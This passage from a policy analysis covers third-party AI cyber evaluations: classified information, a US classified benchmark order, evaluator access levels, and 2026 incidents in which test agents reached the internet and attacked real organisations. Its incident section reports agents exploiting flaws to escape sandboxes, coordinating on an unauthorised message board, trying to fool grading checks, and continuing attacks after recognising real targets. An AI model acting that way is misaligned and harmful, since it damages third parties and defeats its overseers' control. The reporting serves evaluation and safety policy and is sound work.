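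Some of the difficulty is practical. Many agencies have no means of moving information between their classified and unclassified systems, according to a Mondaq commentary on an inspector general's report. A harmless description of a hacking technique might therefore stay on a classified network.

In their 2025 report, the inspectors general concluded that agencies had properly classified the threat information they shared in 2023 and 2024. Officials said they had either kept a document's original classification or followed the official guides. The finding doesn't really contradict the complaints, because a guide may itself require more secrecy than a document's contents justify.

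The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General also reports that CISA shared no classified threat indicators in 2024 because it had decided that the results did not justify the technology and staff time needed to use them. An indicator is a clue that helps a defender recognise an attack, such as the address of an attacker's server. CISA's decision suggests that classified indicators gave defenders little extra protection for the resources they required.

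Classified information can be valuable for AI testing, particularly knowledge of how capable a state's hackers are or which step of an attack they find hardest. This knowledge stays useful longer than a list of server addresses, because attackers can change servers quickly and a test builder has no use for old addresses.

Security clearances can give people outside government access to classified information, but agencies authorise few for sharing cyber threat information. According to the inspectors general, the Department of Homeland Security authorised 256 clearances in 2023 and 396 in 2024 for private sector partners in its information-sharing programmes. The FBI authorised 12 and 19, although seven of the 19 were still under investigation. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, authorised none. These figures exclude clearances granted for other purposes, so a contractor working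 on AI tests might have obtained one by another route.

Over-classification means that some of the information third parties lack would be safe to share, but they still can't use it until an agency releases it.

### A ransomware test and a power-grid test

How much classification affects an evaluation depends on what it tests. One team might test whether a model could help criminals lock a manufacturer's files for ransom, while another might test whether it could help a hostile state black out a region. The table gives a judgement about where each team would find the information it needs.

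| Input | Ransomware attack on a manufacturer | State attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Public | Public |
| Attackers' methods | Mostly public, with fuller case files held by security companies | Public for attacks that investigators have discovered and described, often classified for current ones |
| Undisclosed flaws | Usually unnecessary | Classified where a state holds them, though the team could look for its own |
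| Layout of the target | The team can design an ordinary company network | Sensitive unclassified, held by utilities, equipment makers and regulators |
| Attackers' intentions and best abilities | The aim is money, and past attacks show much of the ability | Mostly classified |
| Likely damage | Partly public, with the rest held by victims and insurers | Mostly sensitive unclassified, with some classified government assessments |

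The ransomware team could do good work without any classified information. It might base its test on the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, one of the 13 cases in the Google survey. The health service published a detailed independent review, and the internal manual of Conti, the group that carried out the attack, later leaked, so the team could study the attack from both the victim's and the attackers' sides. Private case files would help it judge whether that attack was typical.

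Investigators have described in detail the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut off about 225,000 customers. The power-grid team could start there, building a fictional grid and testing whether a model can repeat the known steps. This would usefully test skill with industrial equipment, but it would be weaker evidence about a future attack on a real grid, because the team would have to guess the target's layout and the state's plan.

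The size of the memo's "large proportion" depends on what one counts. In the power-grid column, only two of the six inputs are mainly classified: the undisclosed flaws that states hold, and the states' intentions and best abilities. The memo's claim is therefore true even for this test. But two more inputs, the layout and the likely damage, are mostly unclassified but withheld, so a third party could largely get only the remaining two from public sources.

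A government could make some of the classified information usable without giving outsiders access to it. An office in the US Treasury already does this for banks. It rewrites intelligence about threats to the financial sector at an unclassified level and shares it after the department's intelligence staff have checked it. A security agency could similarly tell test builders which stage of an attack to focus on without revealing how it knows. The builders would have to trust the advice without seeing the evidence, but they would be less likely to spend a year testing the wrong stage.

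## Why the United States classified its cyber benchmark, and what followed

A test can be secret even if everything in it comes from public sources. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale withheld the questions because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so their scores stop reflecting how well they do on new questions. NIST tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment for much the same reason. Neither project appears to need classified material.

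An evaluator can keep four things secret: the source material, the tasks, the threshold and the results. The memo's premise is only about the source material. The classified cyber benchmark that the United States ordered in June 2026 would contradict that premise only if the government had reason to classify the source material.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a testing scheme. They had to consult others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. CAISI, the government's main AI testing body, is part of NIST, so it had only a consulting role.

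The three lead agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order reserves "such a determination" for the Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to the choice of threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both interpret it as also covering whether a particular model crosses the threshold. That may well be how it works in practice, but the order provides only for developers to "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether their model is covered.

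The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer also helps choose these partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

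The agencies must share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd (2026), a Republican senator's letter to the White House, describes this as a decision for the NSA Director, but the order doesn't name anyone to make it. Officials could satisfy the clause by publishing detailed results or by giving each company a private briefing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, provides no new money and leaves the technical roles unclear. Developers may refuse to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find every risk. Federal systems holding sensitive details about unreleased models would also attract hackers.

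The order doesn't explain why the benchmarking process should be classified. It doesn't specify what information the tests should draw on either.

### The reported halt at CAISI

CAISI was already testing models when Trump signed the order. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed tests in classified environments, and AI companies supplied versions with weaker safeguards.

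About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. They said CAISI was still testing models internally, and that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The halt may therefore have resulted partly from a struggle over who controls testing.

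CAISI nevertheless published at least two assessments after the report of the halt. One covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The other, conducted jointly with AISI, covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published that assessment on 23 July, before the deadline for the new framework, and updated it on 12 August. If the report was accurate, the halt either had exceptions or ended early.

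The most likely explanation seems to be an exception for Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and, where appropriate, publish the results. CAISI can also test an open-weight model without a confidential agreement with its developer. The Kimi K3 assessment fits this explanation because it names two Chinese models but refers to the American ones only as a group.

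The halt's effect on the public record is hard to measure because several of CAISI's best-known assessments before June were also of Chinese models. Budd cites two about DeepSeek, and an earlier CAISI evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking. The main loss may be assessments of American models that CAISI might otherwise have published.

The content of the assessments may also have changed. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites a report that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. He asks why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, but also cites the Kimi K3 assessment that CAISI had published three weeks before the letter.

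ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, is too broad in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". In October the centre had worked with Scale on DualChem and, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), published advice with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. But neither was an assessment of how well a named American model can hack.

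### What the joint assessment measured

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows how much government testers can learn without a classified benchmark. AISI and CAISI used both public and private tests. The main public one, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The other main test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

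| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Not given in the text |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. They also reported that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks.

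These are useful findings about national security, and the agencies could explain them to the public. They don't show whether Kimi K3 would help a hostile state that already has good hackers, and a classified benchmark might be a better test of that.

### From the August framework to December

According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the White House completed the framework by its deadline at the beginning of August but didn't release it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. An official wouldn't say how the government would disclose results, which measures it would use or when the scheme would start. Officials were still discussing these points with the companies.

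Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed.

The framework also reportedly excludes open-weight models, and there is a practical reason for this. Thirty days of early access can help the government prepare for a model that a company will release gradually, but the government can't choose who gets a model that anyone can download. It can also test such a model after release without asking permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

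But this is a poor reason to ignore an open-weight model before release, when its developer could still delay it or strengthen its safeguards. The exclusion would presumably apply to American developers such as Reflection as well as Chinese ones. The voluntary scheme leaves out models that are especially hard to control after release, partly because a criminal who runs one privately avoids the monitoring that a company can apply to its own service.

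In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He didn't confirm whether the voluntary scheme was running or whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). In June, DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to one of the leading models. The NSA may know a great deal about attackers, but it still needs the companies' cooperation to test their newest models.

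Control over testing then moved closer to the White House. After Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that the administration planned to have three of its senior officials answer to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The Force's recommendations could change the framework again in early 2027.

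A statement of 2 December gives some idea of what the security agencies are willing to publish. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, the methods that keep data and communications secret. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they didn't pose an immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, so a bank could learn from the statement that it should upgrade its security sooner, but not which systems to upgrade first.

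### Reasons to keep a test secret

Keeping tasks out of models' training data is a good reason to withhold them, but ordinary confidentiality is often enough, as with DualChem. However, a tester who sends private tasks through a company's normal service reveals them to the company. Running the model in a classified environment can avoid this, even if the tasks contain nothing that a government would normally classify.

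A test can also reveal what a government can do or what it fears. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. For example, a task might rely on a flaw in a popular router that the NSA has kept secret for its own use. If the agency published the task, the router's maker would fix the flaw and other governments would learn that the NSA knew about it. Even a list of topics could be revealing. If half the tasks concerned one type of water-plant controller, an attacker might reasonably guess that those controllers were vulnerable.

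The same argument can apply to a threshold. A threshold based on what the best foreign hackers can do might reveal an intelligence agency's estimate of their abilities. A company that knew the threshold might also train its model to score just below it. But participating companies will probably learn whether their own models qualify, so after several models they may be able to guess roughly where the threshold is.

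Finally, a ranking of models by hacking ability is useful to companies buying defensive tools, but it could also help attackers choose a model. Campus Technology adds that detailed benchmarks could show attackers how to test and improve their own systems.

This is a weaker reason to hide overall scores for models already on sale. Developers advertise such scores themselves, and attackers can try the models. It is a much better reason to hide the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards, or the working exploits a model produced during a test.

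Of these reasons, only the risk of exposing a government's abilities, knowledge or fears clearly calls for formal classification. How strong that reason is depends on what the NSA put in the benchmark, which outsiders can't check.

### What secrecy costs

Classifying a benchmark makes its mistakes harder to find. Because the tasks in Meta's benchmark were public, Google's Project Naptime could retest models on them and show that poor tools had lowered the earlier scores. If the tasks had been classified, only people with clearance and a need to know could have tried a better set-up. A similar mistake in the NSA's benchmark could let a dangerous model score below the threshold, and only a small group would be able to notice.

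Publishing methods also keeps readers from reading too much into a result. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) used the joint assessment to argue that open-weight models were catching up. It also pointed out that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark, and that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison wasn't with the versions people normally use. Because AISI and CAISI had disclosed both facts themselves, outsiders could judge the evidence, which they can't do with a classified score.

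Classification also shrinks the already small group of experts who can review a test. A Canadian specialist in industrial controllers or an American professor without clearance could review a public range, and perhaps a private one under a confidentiality agreement, but normally not a classified test. Hickok suggests that even a model's developers might not learn its result if they lack clearance. Developers are well placed to notice when a test has used their model badly.

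Classification also creates a problem of trust. Campus Technology points out that customers won't know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how one model compared with another. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where outsiders can examine at least some of the criteria and records. She doubts that many foreign governments would rely on the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

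On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a letter dated 3 August from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow method of getting past the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

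The department did this under export controls, not the June order. But a company that has seen a product shut down because of a secret finding may doubt that a "voluntary" classified test is entirely voluntary. The senators asked for public standards, a way for companies to challenge decisions, and an explanation of whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

Concern about secrecy extends beyond Democrats and critics of the security agencies. Budd praises the NSA's expertise and wants it to work with CAISI, but he asks the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

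### AISI's compromise

UK AISI publishes much more about its tests, though it keeps many of the tasks private. It describes the kinds of test it uses, has explained why it chose particular open-weight models for comparison, and publishes results for named American models. In spring 2026, for example, Digital Today reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the institute's hardest tasks. The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one problem that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

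AISI's description of The Last Ones shows how much an evaluator can safely reveal. Readers learn the size of the test and that it has no active defenders, so they can tell that it is easier than attacking a well-monitored company. But they don't get instructions that a developer could use to train a model.

| Part of the evaluation | AISI's usual practice | The US classified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
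| Source material | Largely the knowledge of security professionals | Not public |
| Tasks | Often private, but described in outline | Classified |
| Threshold | Results don't decide a model's legal status | Classified |
| Results | Often published for named models | Shared "as appropriate", with no public rule |

Britain has been open about its testing even though an intelligence agency is involved. The NCSC, which helped review Zero Energy and explained its results to the public, is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. AISI may also do classified work that it doesn't discuss, but its published results show that a government can warn people about what models can do without releasing the tasks.

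The United States could copy much of this. The NSA could keep its tasks and exact threshold secret but publish the kinds of skill it tests, the computing budget, whether safeguards were on, and a rough result for each model after its release. Outsiders still couldn't check the tasks for mistakes.

### Using federally funded laboratories as a check

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, recommended in October 2026 that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors to check them. It proposed using FFRDCs, the non-profit laboratories that work mainly for government sponsors. Its candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

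FAS is mainly worried that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. FAS's description slightly simplifies the order, which has three agencies develop the benchmark and doesn't clearly state who applies the threshold. The objection doesn't depend on that detail, because all three agencies are part of the same government process.

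FFRDCs already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience working with the security agencies. Their agreements with sponsors also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. FAS compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it.

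FAS acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the laboratories already have Defense Department contracts. Time may be harder to find, since an assessor that needed ten days with each model would use a third of the 30-day access period. A laboratory could save much of that time by checking the benchmark in advance. It could repeat some of the NSA's tests on older models and look for tasks with unintended shortcuts, and would then need to examine only the borderline results for new models.

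The laboratories would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so under this proposal the department would choose who checks its own agency's work. The laboratories might hesitate to criticise an important customer. Having another department commission the review would help, as would letting the laboratories publish an unclassified summary of any disagreement.

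The proposal is still clearly better than no outside check, because some of the best-qualified reviewers could see the tasks without making them public. It would do less for public trust, since outsiders would have to trust the laboratories as well as the NSA. University groups and small security companies would still be excluded unless an FFRDC could bring in their staff with the right clearances.

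### Whether the order refutes the premise

The order classifies a benchmarking process, but that doesn't show that most of the information needed for cyber misuse evaluations is classified. US rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive. The NSA could therefore build a benchmark from published flaws and ordinary network designs, then classify it because the selection revealed the agency's concerns.

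The government's division of work also supports the memo's premise. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cybersecurity. Officials would have little reason to keep that role if useful tests generally required secret information.

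The NSA's benchmark may depend heavily on classified knowledge, especially if it compares models with foreign intelligence agencies. Officials put security agencies in charge, which is some evidence that they thought such knowledge would improve the test. But even if the benchmark does depend on it, that would only show that one important kind of evaluation needs classified inputs, and most of the information could still be unclassified.

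The order is a bigger problem for the memo's conclusion. Even if a third party could build an equally good test from public information, it would need permission to compare its results with the government's or learn the official threshold. A funder could still pay for that test, and the results might be valuable to companies and the public, but they wouldn't determine which models the US government treats as covered frontier models unless the NSA chose to use them.

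## What access outside evaluators need, and the risks it brings

A third party that has built a good test still needs a model to run it on. Thurnherr and colleagues' premise about access applies only to building the test, and it holds for most cyber tests. A team developing a simulated network can try it out on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without asking a developer for access, and can check that the machines connect, the scoring works and each attempt leaves a usable record.

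Open models are less useful for checking the hardest parts of a new cyber range. If they all get stuck halfway through, the builder can't tell whether the next step is difficult or broken, and has to pay a skilled person to find out. That cost is manageable, but it is harder for an evaluator to run the finished test on a new model that a company controls.

### Why an ordinary account isn't enough

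An evaluator could run a black-box test through an ordinary account, but with a recent model this would largely test the company's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public models would have blocked the attacks that three of its models carried out during tests.

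A test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do, but not what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. A low score on such a test is also hard to interpret, as with Amazon's Nova Premier.

Some companies offer an intermediate level of access. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets security researchers and gives them more permissive models for defensive work, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. A third-party evaluator might get useful access this way, but OpenAI would still decide whether to admit the evaluator.

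Ordinary customers also face limits on how much they can use a model in a given time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that these limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. For example, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%.

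A public funder could easily pay for those extra attempts, since a hundred would come to roughly $17,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. It could also pay for longer attempts, which tend to raise scores. But only the developer can lift the usage limit, switch off the classifiers or supply a model before its release.

### How much "black-box" can include

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have. They propose three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

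| | Level 1: black-box | Level 2: grey-box | Level 3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Use it before release, including versions without refusal training; switch off its classifiers; read its reasoning | Retrain it on chosen examples; see how likely it was to pick each word; see the classifiers' responses | Inspect and alter its internal workings; test the classifiers separately |
| Information | Outline of training data, standing instructions, list of safeguards | Detailed settings and testing methods | Full internal test reports and details of the training data |
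| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | The largest jumps, or when the release depends on the result |

Even the first level gives an evaluator access that ordinary customers don't have. It includes a "helpful-only" model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This access still counts as black-box because the evaluator never sees the model's weights or internal calculations.

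The memo's table lists the model access needed for a cyber test as "none". This is about right for writing the test, but a serious run on a leading model needs most of the items in the first column. "Black-box" describes only which parts of a model an evaluator can see, so a black-box evaluator may still need the developer's help.

The higher levels of access would improve some cyber tests more than others. Retraining matters most for tests that assume attackers have stolen the model's weights. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word can estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer without having to ask it hundreds of times. These probabilities are probably less useful on a cyber range, where success depends on thousands of choices and on how the network responds to them.

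Charnock and colleagues based their levels on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, a word the Code doesn't define. Charnock and colleagues think the Code requires at least the first level, but acknowledge that others could interpret it differently.

They present 20 business days as enough time for evaluators to design new tests, but also say that evaluators at the first level won't have time to design any. A team that had already built and debugged its test on open models would avoid much of this time pressure and could spend the four weeks on elicitation and repeated runs.

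### What evaluators receive in practice

Most outside evaluators have had much less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. They found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information up to January 2026, so they may have missed private arrangements.

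Government bodies get deeper access than other evaluators, though not always more time. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for ways around them. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI has tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sells. But AISI was also one of the evaluators that had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. The American voluntary framework allows the government up to 30 days with a model, about the same as the Code's 20 business days, but it guarantees nothing to third parties.

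Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators usually get black-box access, limited information that they often can't verify, and days of testing instead of weeks. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that companies' policies vary widely and some allow almost no outside access to unreleased models.

Contractors can avoid part of the problem by letting the developer run the tests. Irregular, for example, builds test environments, and Anthropic runs its models in them with the misuse classifiers off, so it doesn't have to trust an outside group with an unrestricted model. But the developer sees the tasks and can control both the elicitation and what the public learns.

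A public body could take the developer's place in this arrangement. For example, a university might write a test using open models and pass it to AISI, which already has access to some closed models with their safeguards off. The university would then need no special access. The memo's premise works best when one group writes the tests and another runs them. It works much less well for a third party that wants to choose the models, run the tests and publish the results by itself.

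### RUSI's conditions for sharing a model

Developers restrict access partly because an evaluator could leak or misuse what it receives. To map these risks, RUSI gathered views from 39 experts through three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and separate consultations. The experts included evaluators, security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models and non-government evaluators.

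Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Getting past its safeguards | Use in real attacks | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

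Black-box access is therefore among the safest kinds overall, but it still carries risks. Someone with this access can train a partial copy of the model if they collect enough of its answers, or tell others how to get past its safeguards. These ratings are expert judgements, since companies have disclosed few incidents that could be used to test them. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

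They recommend security measures that would be familiar to any bank or defence contractor:

- Developers should give evaluators only the access a particular test needs, and accounts should expire automatically when it ends.
- Evaluators should use hardware security keys, and developers should assess evaluators' security before granting access.
- Both sides should review records of what evaluators did with the model.
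- Contracts should require evaluators to report a breach, and to report newly discovered dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours.

Most established security companies could probably meet these conditions. A small university group might need help, particularly with staff vetting and secure storage, but none of the conditions requires a government laboratory.

Hurel and colleagues' paper adopts Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access, but its table moves the model's raw chain of thought and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from the first level to the second. This is awkward because one of the paper's main recommendations is a shared vocabulary. A company could promise "level 1 access" and provide far less than the evaluator expected, so a funder should list each item in the agreement.

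Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate abuse by people, accidents, and misbehaviour by the model, but concentrate on the first two. Their measures mainly protect the model from its testers. Within three months of publication, it was clear that people outside the test might also need protection from the model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during cyber tests. The table combines their own accounts, including OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

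| | OpenAI | Anthropic, using Irregular's environments | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8–19 July | From April | 25–28 July |
| Did the testers mean to allow internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| Known outside effects | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Models broke into three organisations' systems | Attempts failed, with no known harm |
| How the testers found out | A security alert on 19 July | A review of old test records on 23–24 July | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July |

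OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The agents used previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were looking for help with their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed the first sign that led it to discover its agents' role in the attack.

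OpenAI attributes the behaviour to agents trying to cheat, continuing when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. OpenAI also says it had failed to extend the monitoring it used elsewhere to these tests. The system in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

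People had also missed earlier chances to intervene. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. OpenAI's technical report adds that an alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the same unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigation also found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how ExploitGym marked answers. Many already had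 the right answer but thought they had to fool a further check. OpenAI says that its version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

The investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but it covers little of what OpenAI's staff did. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of METR's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, for which OpenAI's own account is the main source.

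After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, a model was attempting a CTF in an environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used it to get into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

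Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because it had given them false information. That conclusion suits Anthropic and is only partly convincing. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company's system was real and continued anyway, although in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

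UK AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access. In ten of its 122 attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI's breakdown, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, attributes 17 of the 19 such actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. AISI contained it three days after it started, within about an hour of discovering it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

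The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI identified five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

### Whether outside evaluators are the weak point

The most serious of these incidents happened at a developer, in an environment run by the developer. A government institute with a good reputation for cyber testing also had an incident. Keeping tests away from third parties would therefore not have prevented most of the trouble.

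The incident rates don't show which kind of organisation is safest. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs and in roughly one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed, but AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic's total covers all the tests in which a model could have got online. Organisations also find incidents only if they look, so a small evaluator with a clean record may never have checked its logs. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

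One failure does count against using outside contractors. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about whether the test machines could reach the internet, and neither company checked. This can happen between teams in one company, but it is more likely when one organisation builds the environment and another writes the instructions. The resulting incidents also took the longest to notice. The first happened in April and was found about three months later, compared with eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert.

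Anthropic says either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections in advance or monitoring the tests live, and that it is handling the repairs as if they were its own responsibility. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that Irregular promised a white paper after further evaluation and said the discoveries had led the industry to investigate such incidents more deeply.

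Testing a model with its safeguards off also increases the danger, whoever runs the test. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Evaluators can't simply adopt that set-up, because it might also hide the abilities they are trying to measure.

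However, they can keep safeguards that only monitor the model. A classifier that blocks an attack lowers the model's score, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person lowers it only if that person has to stop the run. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all its tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The value of this monitoring is a strong reason to give outside evaluators the raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues value the chain of thought mainly because it helps evaluators interpret results, but after July 2026 evaluators also need it for basic safety.

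### What a funder could require

The incidents suggest several conditions that a funder could write into a grant or contract:

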